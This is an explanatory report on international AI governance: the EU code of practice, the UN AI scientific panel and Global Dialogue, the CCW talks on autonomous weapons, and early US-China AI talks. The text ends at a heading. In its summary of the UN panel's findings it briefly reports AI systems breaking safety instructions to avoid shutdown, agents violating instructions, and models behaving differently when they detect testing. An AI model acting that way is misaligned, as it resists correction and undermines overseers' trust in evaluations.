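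Companies have objected to the content too. Meta called the code too restrictive and said it took Europe "down the wrong path", TechInformed reported, while xAI accused the code of "overreach". But xAI agreed to sign the safety and security chapter, saying that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. So at least one critic found the rules on dangerous capabilities easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency.

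The chapter's chairs wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, rules meant for a few very capable models would also apply to ordinary ones, and the AI Office would have to spread its staff across all of them.

The same chairs called their chapter "a starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested more cautiously that it might indicate which practices will shape expectations elsewhere. Some influence outside Europe is plausible. If a developer has outside experts test a model for the European market and then sells the same model in Brazil, Brazilian users benefit from a test their own government never required. A company that already has a framework and a team of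 evaluators for Europe may also find it simpler to use them everywhere.

Getting other governments to adopt the code as law would be much harder. They could easily copy the chapter, but without a law like the AI Act and an office to enforce it, they would have another set of voluntary commitments. Even in Europe the code may be temporary. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that EU product law relies heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, and the first draft described the code as a bridge until such standards exist for general-purpose models. The Commission's powers also cover only the EU market. It could order a company to withdraw a model there, but the company could keep selling it elsewhere.

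The EU's leaders do not seem to expect the code to spread by itself. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, hoped to discuss global governance with the new Congress but expected it to take time.

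## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The EU could regulate AI companies because its members had given it the power to legislate. The UN General Assembly's 193 member states each have one vote and can adopt resolutions by majority, but these resolutions generally do not bind states. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and an annual Dialogue, and asked neither to write rules.

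### From an advisory body to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts, in October 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report, published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The body also considered an international AI agency but did not propose creating one at that stage.

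Governments took up the two milder ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology, in which they committed to establishing the panel and starting the Dialogue. The Compact left open who would choose the scientists and whether the Dialogue would end in an agreed text. According to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*, the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks on these details, which made them responsible for drafting the text.

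The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the work of both the panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Its members can therefore report that governments have no reliable way to check a developer's safety tests, but they cannot recommend a law that would give governments access.

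The Dialogue is "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs then write a summary. Governments do not have to agree to the summary, and it does not commit them to anything.

The military exclusion is poorly suited to general-purpose models. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, the panel may assess the danger of criminals using it, but not of an army using it in the same way. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) objected that the exclusion could leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses. The exclusion probably made consensus easier, because no military power had to discuss its own programmes. The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in separate resolutions.

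### What the negotiators dropped

Early versions of the mandate were more ambitious. Under the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the co-facilitators compiled in February, the panel would have scanned for future developments and offered "early warnings". Under the first full draft, which followed in March, the Secretary-General would have appointed a committee of 20 experts to control the panel's findings, and the Assembly would have elected a 40-member committee to contribute to them, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

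In May the co-facilitators proposed a permanent "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year. It would have given governments a regular place to discuss the panel's work between Dialogues. They also proposed that an independent committee appoint the panel's scientists, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The second revision in June, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), included neither proposal and introduced the word "non-prescriptive".

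Negotiators changed the clause on what governments would eventually produce in every version:

| Version in 2025 | What governments would produce on AI governance |
|---|---|
| First revision, May | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, June | A chapter in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, June | A General Assembly resolution, before the review |
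| Fourth revision, July | A declaration, through intergovernmental negotiations |
| Adopted text, August | "Common understandings", through intergovernmental consultations |

The co-facilitators meant the fourth revision to be the last. In a letter of 17 July, Costa Rica's ambassador Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague placed it under a silence procedure, so the text would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Presumably at least one did, because the resolution the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later no longer mentioned a declaration or negotiations.

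The drafts do not record who asked for each change. Global Partners Digital reported in June that the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, could not support the text as it stood and wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies. Global Partners Digital itself wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only by states, which would exclude civil society. So even some people who wanted stronger governance of AI had doubts about the proposal for a negotiated text.

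Some provisions became stronger. The second revision only encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the final text requires them to. The loss of "early warnings" may not matter much, because the panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary.

### Forty scientists and a recorded vote

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's 40 seats. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then recommended a single list to the Assembly, with no more than two people of any nationality. The list includes two Americans and two Chinese, and all members serve in a personal capacity.

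On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than seventy member states cast no vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

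When the General Assembly voted in February on appointments to the panel, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating them pass without a vote. Its February objection would have stopped the appointments in a body that works by consensus, but the Assembly can decide by vote, so the objection only put the disagreement on record. The vote could not, however, oblige the United States to cooperate with the panel.

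The members chose two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report.

### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. Its members declare broad agreement with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She summarised the conclusions as "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

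The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Tests quickly stop distinguishing between good models because they all score near the top. On most of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

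Concentration is easier to measure. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies developed 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

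The panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous systems under human control. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the panel also reports growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions. It finds no scientific guarantee that they will not do so again.

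The findings on jobs are less settled. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that national institutions influence how AI affects workers. This is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

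The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make rules, but by the time it exists, it may be too late for the rules to help. This is a difficult message for a panel that may not prescribe policy, because it suggests that governments act before the science is complete without specifying what they should do. In places, the panel comes close to prescribing policy. It lists national and regional AI safety institutes as a way to build governments' capacity, and says that a global fund for AI, which Guterres has proposed, may help. Guterres, who is free to recommend policy, told governments "Do not wait" when the report was released.

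### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the meeting. Beforehand, the United Nations invited governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups to make written submissions on its themes and structure.

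With so many participants, there was little time for them to respond to one another. If each of 170 states had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken eight and a half hours. Governments had also received the panel's report only five days before the meeting, so it is unlikely that many officials revised their positions in response.

Many developing countries put capacity-building first, which means access to computing power, trained staff and models that work in local languages. Others put more weight on safety and rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. Positions also differed within blocs. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the February debate, but its own statement in Geneva included human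 rights language that was missing from the group's statement.

Safety and capacity-building overlap more than these speeches suggest. The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so a government that trains its own evaluators both builds capacity and improves safety. But the two priorities compete for money, and a country with few computers may reasonably want more computers first.

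The EJIL: Talk! post identifies universal access to AI as the subject most likely to produce commitments. In their statements, however, the governments said very little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace or security.

The co-chairs' summary is the only outcome document the resolution requires. Since governments do not adopt it, López and Tammsaar did not have to get the two camps to agree, and a government that dislikes a passage can ignore it. Its main use will be in 2027, when the next co-chairs must take it into account in their consultations.

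### A seat for everyone

One argument for a universal forum is that many countries are missing from the others. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The G7 has seven members and the network of AI institutes has ten. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, many of them in countries whose governments have no say in how companies build or test it. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called the resolution a timely and substantive step when consensus was elusive.

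Broad membership also has practical value. A scam in East Africa may run through mobile payment services in a local language, and testers in London or San Francisco could easily miss it. A forum that includes Kenya and Uganda is more likely to hear about it.

The American objection was partly about sovereignty. The US delegate urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This misdescribes the resolution, which gives neither body the power to regulate, but it makes more sense as a prediction of where their work might lead. Three of the five drafts between March and July 2025 pointed towards a declaration or resolution on AI governance, and a government that opposes all global rules has reason to object before drafting of such a text begins.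 The delegate's list of core missions is somewhat ironic, though, because the resolution excludes military AI, which has the most direct link to peace and security, from both bodies' work.

A more practical objection is that 193 governments will rarely agree on anything specific. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that agreement among all the members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

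### What governments could decide in 2027

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first full annual report should be ready for it, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The resolution requires the second pair of co-chairs, unlike the first, to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

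The value of those understandings will depend on how specific they are. Governments could agree, for example, that developers should report serious incidents to a national authority and that authorities should share the reports. That would give later negotiators a starting point. Agreeing only that safety, capacity-building and human rights are priorities would add nothing, because the resolution already lists those topics.

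The understandings then feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At the review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. It could end both bodies, or restore some of what negotiators removed in 2025, such as the standing plenary or the declaration. The resolution sets no default if the Assembly decides nothing, although the panel members' terms run until February 2029.

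The Assembly can go further and open negotiations on a treaty. It could adopt the treaty by vote, though outvoted states could decline to join. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association, called the prospect of a treaty before the 2027 Dialogue "difficult", Stokel-Walker reports. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

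### The Security Council's unused power

The Security Council can bind every UN member state without a treaty. It took up AI on 23 September 2026 but has not imposed any duties on states concerning frontier AI.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council determines that something threatens international peace, Chapter VII allows it to order sanctions and other measures. It has occasionally used this power to require all states to adopt new laws. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, required laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could, in principle, require every state to make its developers secure any model that gives serious help in building such weapons. Governments would not have to ratify the decision, and the military exclusion in resolution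 79/325 would not apply.

A decision of this kind needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Companies in China and the United States develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. President Trump's rejection of global control of AI that same month makes an American veto very likely. China might also veto a decision that placed heavy duties on its own developers.

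Even without a veto, Security Council members would have to agree that frontier AI, or some use of it, is a threat to the peace. Resolution 1540 dealt with weapons that most states had already renounced by treaty, but no comparable treaty exists for AI models. The resolution also drew complaints that fifteen governments were legislating for everyone else, and a resolution on AI would probably draw more such complaints from countries that want better access to the technology.

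### Does dialogue replace action?

Critics argue that meetings like the one in Geneva let governments appear busy while companies carry on as before. The mandate partly supports this criticism, since the resolution allows for two days of discussion a year and sets no deadline for any rule. Ministers can attend and speak about safety without committing to anything.

After the Dialogue in Geneva, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. The Commission has no power to make rules, and an open letter criticized it for having no members from civil society or universities. Participants in the ITU's standards sessions that week did more concrete work, starting an international project to develop ways of testing AI models. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments and buyers can later require them.

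But the charge holds only if the Dialogue is taking the place of a stronger measure that governments would otherwise have adopted. The negotiating record suggests that they were not ready for one. In July 2025 they had a draft that would have committed them only to negotiating a non-binding declaration, and they replaced that clause with a softer one almost a year before the Dialogue first met.

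## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's two new AI bodies may not deal with military uses, but diplomats in Geneva have been discussing one such use, autonomous weapons, since 2014. Although the talks don't concern frontier models, they are the longest attempt to turn discussion of an AI subject into a treaty. Unlike the AI summits, they take place under an existing convention and have a written mandate.

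An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Suppose an army sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles. If the drone's sensors mistake a farmer's tractor for one, nobody can call off the attack. A drone that a pilot steers to its target by video is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas* counts anti-personnel mines among them.

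### The convention and its protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. It is a framework convention, with its rules on particular weapons in five protocols:

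- Protocol I (1980) bans weapons that injure people with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II (1980, with stricter rules added in 1996) restricts mines and booby-traps.
- Protocol III (1980) restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV (1995) bans lasers designed to blind people.
- Protocol V (2003) deals with explosives left behind after a war.

A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of its protocols but can decline the rest, including any sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

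The parties to the CCW last agreed a new protocol in 2003, 23 years ago. That agreement, Protocol V, is mainly about clearing unexploded shells and bombs after fighting ends, and it does not ban any weapon. The CCW last restricted the use of a weapon in 1995 and 1996. Critics often say that it has made no law since 1995, which is wrong if taken literally but right if they mean restrictions of that kind. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays the Guardian's version of this criticism, that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years.

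The states in the Geneva talks decide by consensus, even on the agenda and on who may speak. In 2025 their annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the meeting's Ugandan president had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be short, so delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

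### From informal meetings to a set of elements

The first meetings on autonomous weapons, from 2014, were informal exchanges among experts. In 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created a group of governmental experts, open to any party, which began work in 2017. Most of its members are diplomats from the parties' delegations. A November 2018 proposal to move the talks to a higher level failed, mainly because of Russia and a few other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*.

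In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles created no new duties, which helps explain why every party could accept them. Many parties wanted to ban the weapons, but the Sixth Review Conference ended in December 2021 without a conclusive agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported.

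The next important mandate came from a meeting in November 2023. Russia objected to observers taking part, so the parties, unusually, met informally throughout and negotiated the outcome in private. A UN document records that they told the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* dismissed the terms set for the talks as "another weak mandate". The mandate left open whether the talks would ever produce a treaty, but for three years delegates argued over draft paragraphs instead of exchanging general statements.

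### The report of September 2026

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote the drafts. The July 2026 version defined autonomous weapons, banned some and regulated others, and emphasized people's role in the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Campaigners had found gaps in earlier versions. In 2025 the British group Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that the draft lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it considered critical.

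Delegates spent much of their time on two expressions, "lethal" and "context-appropriate human control and judgment". According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states wanted it out. Keeping the word could exempt a weapon designed to disable equipment from the rules, even if it could also kill people. Governments could read the second expression as requiring anything from a person watching each strike to a commander setting limits in advance.

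Austria warned that accepting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage the discussions for decades. The United States thought the group could achieve both quality and consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of its last session, on the night of 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the text as "significantly watered down". Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reported that the Americans and Russians had deleted or diluted widely supported provisions. According to Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, the states kept a definition and some basic principles.

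Türkiye accepted the report but put its reservations on record. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that the references to human control set no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control over a weapon. The delegate also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Most of the other members wanted such an instrument, so the group had fulfilled its mandate without all its members agreeing on how the result could be used.

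### The dispute over new law

The United States argues that existing humanitarian law supplies the right concepts, and that new ones would make the law less clear. In 2025 it objected to a new term on control, which it feared would lead to "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. This legal concern is reasonable, because if one army takes "human control" to mean a veto over every strike and another takes it to mean a time limit, they will follow different rules under the same agreement. Austria replied that the law already links control to predictability, and that states had introduced new concepts before when technology required them.

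The American argument is a better case for careful drafting than for having no treaty, because negotiators could define the term. But the United States, like Russia, also prefers voluntary guidelines to a protocol and open-ended discussions to negotiations, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough. On the record, it often complains about procedure, arguing that the CCW's rules on observers are vague and that observers have politicised the meetings. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, Russia said in 2024 that a non-governmental group should make only one statement, informally, after states had finished discussing the whole agenda and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Campaigners suspect that Russia wants to avoid criticism of its alleged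 use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

Israel also opposes binding rules. In the dispute over the word "lethal", Israel, China, Russia and the United States relied on the expert group's mandate and title, which both contain it. On that view, a group that the parties set up to discuss lethal weapons has no authority to write rules for other weapons. The argument is formally sound, but the parties could have changed the mandate.

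A defender of all three governments might add that a machine could identify some targets more reliably than a frightened soldier, so a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* instead starts from the problem that users will probably not know who or what their weapon will strike. The law requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. It is difficult to see how a commander can weigh the harm of an attack without knowing where it will happen or who will be nearby.

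The Red Cross therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. An army might still send the drone from the earlier example after armoured vehicles, perhaps for a shorter time and far from any village, but it could not send one to hunt for people. Because these rules could still allow weapons that are accurate against tanks, the argument from accuracy mostly counts against a broader ban than the one the Red Cross proposes.

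Governments that want a treaty also say time is short. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. The UN human rights office warned that without a ban, such weapons could also reach armed groups and criminals.

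### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly cannot order the CCW to negotiate, but its votes show how isolated the opponents are. It adopted its first resolution on these weapons in 2023. A later resolution, in December 2024, received 166 votes in favour, the figure given in Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*. The United States voted for that resolution but has since changed sides. The effect in Geneva was small. The CCW's parties met in November 2024, days after the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the later resolution, and finished "without notable progress", according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

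On 29 October 2026 the disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a seat, voted again, and 163 states supported a call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

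The 163 votes do not mean that 163 states want a treaty. The call was for "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Other counts measure firmer support:

| When | Who counted | Number of states | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Article 36 | 42 | Using the draft elements as a basis for negotiations |
| August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | More than 70 | Moving to negotiations based on the elements |
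| October 2026 | Disarmament committee | 163 | Negotiating "an instrument" |
| November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 300 organisations that campaigns for a treaty, said that 66 of the states in its August count were CCW parties, just over half of the convention's membership. It published its November figure midway through the Seventh Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Support was growing by any of these measures, but under consensus even a large majority could do little without the governments that voted no.

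### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two ambitious proposals for a mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. The United States suggested spreading any negotiations over five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

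Delegates couldn't start on any of this because Russia blocked the agenda, objecting to letting observers take part in the debate. The observers included the European Union, which Russia accused of "irresponsible behaviour", Folha de Pernambuco reported. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, sent delegates into informal consultations before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. The talks continued informally, as they had in 2023.

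In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the last two days. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account of the motives is partisan. But according to Yeni Şafak, Thöni confirmed to reporters that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate".

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
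|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
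| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

On Thursday the alternatives were still in square brackets, so the majority had not conceded anything. The "framework protocol" that appeared on Friday afternoon puzzled delegates, because the CCW is already a framework convention. The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions resembled a compromise that France had promoted during the week.

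The majority then made several concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A diplomat without instructions cannot be persuaded on the spot, so the other delegations could either weaken the text further or go home without one. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both expressions had been removed by half past three. The conference finished shortly before five in the morning.

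The loss of the word "protocol" probably did more damage than the later loss of "negotiate", which most news reports concentrated on. A group told to elaborate a protocol would still have been writing a treaty, as the Council of Europe's committee did under a mandate to "elaborate". By two o'clock on Saturday the Geneva text no longer required a legal instrument, so even a mandate to negotiate "an instrument" could have ended in guidelines. In the last hour and a half, Russia mainly gained the freedom to say that no negotiations had begun.

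The procedural quarrels also kept the review conference from its job of examining how parties apply the existing rules on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that this had happened at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

### What the group may do by 2028

Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument. It can also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reported, but no one has promised a treaty.

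Turning the mandate into an adopted protocol requires three decisions, each by consensus. The group has to agree on a text, then agree to recommend that it be legally binding, and the CCW's parties have to adopt it at a later meeting. If 127 parties wanted a protocol in 2028 and one preferred guidelines, the 127 could accept guidelines, send the text forward without a recommendation, or extend the talks again.

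The mandate still allows the group to write prohibitions, but a delegate who proposes a ban can no longer argue that it requires one. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The September report gives the group a definition to start from, although it is weaker than the one in the July draft.

Some observers find it odd that Russia fights so hard over a protocol it could decline to join. One reason may be that a protocol would give other governments and courts an agreed standard for judging Russia's conduct, and such standards sometimes develop into customary law. Russia would also find it awkward to later dismiss a text it had allowed through by consensus.

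### Progress or failure

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement describing the mandate as "a significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

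Tegmark's remark is unfair to the mandate's wording, which is a small advance on 2023. The parties asked the expert group then for elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself, with advice on its legal status. Russia and the United States did not block this change, although both had preferred discussions.

The outcome looks much worse compared with what most governments had asked for. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but they will finish that year without having formally started to negotiate. The two extra years do nothing about the main obstacle, because the states that refused a treaty mandate in November can refuse the treaty in 2028 for the same reasons. Unless one of them changes its policy, the most likely result is a set of guidelines or another extension. Guidelines could help armies that want to follow them, but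 the Red Cross is probably more worried about armies that do not.

### Leaving the CCW

Several critics have concluded that the majority should pursue rules outside the CCW. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to do so. Before the conference, Belgium had warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention.

States that want a treaty have one route that does not require them to leave the Geneva forum. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. This would get around a veto over starting negotiations, but it would not by itself settle how the conference adopts a text. Russia would be entitled to attend and to insist on consensus again.

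The other route is a separate treaty, negotiated through the General Assembly or at a conference that willing governments convene. States moved their work on anti-personnel mines out of the CCW in the 1990s, and later did the same with cluster munitions. A conference outside the CCW could set its own rules and decide by vote. The majority could then restore the July draft, add a ban on weapons that target people, and finish within a year or two.

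A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would leave out the countries that make the weapons, which is the usual objection to it. The objection is weaker than it first appears, because those countries could also decline to join a CCW protocol. But they would have no part in writing an outside treaty, which would make them less likely to accept it later or follow it without joining. Some governments may also be reluctant to move the talks elsewhere. The resolution that 163 states supported in October asked for negotiations in the CCW, so that support doesn't show how many of them would attend talks in another forum. Türkiye has said that it wants the discussions to stay in the CCW and proceed by consensus.

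Governments that want a treaty can put off choosing between the Geneva talks and a conference that decides by vote. They can spend 2027 working on the text in Geneva, where the military powers have to say which sentences they object to. If Russia or the United States then blocks a protocol in 2028, the others could take a nearly finished draft to a voting conference. Waiting would mean two more years without rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who pressed for a faster timetable, leaves office at the end of 2026.

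## The United States, China and the groupings each leads

Any party to the Geneva talks can block a text by objecting. The United States and China can effectively block a frontier AI treaty without attending the talks, because a treaty without them would not cover most of the leading developers. An agreement between the two governments may therefore matter more than a declaration with eighty signatures.

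So far the United States and China have agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials also describe an understanding on military decisions. Each country also leads a wider grouping that does not include the other.

### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks devoted to AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in California six months earlier. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

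On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement about one decision, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance. It probably required little change from either, since neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. But both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later.

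They announced no second round of AI talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

### Beijing, May 2026

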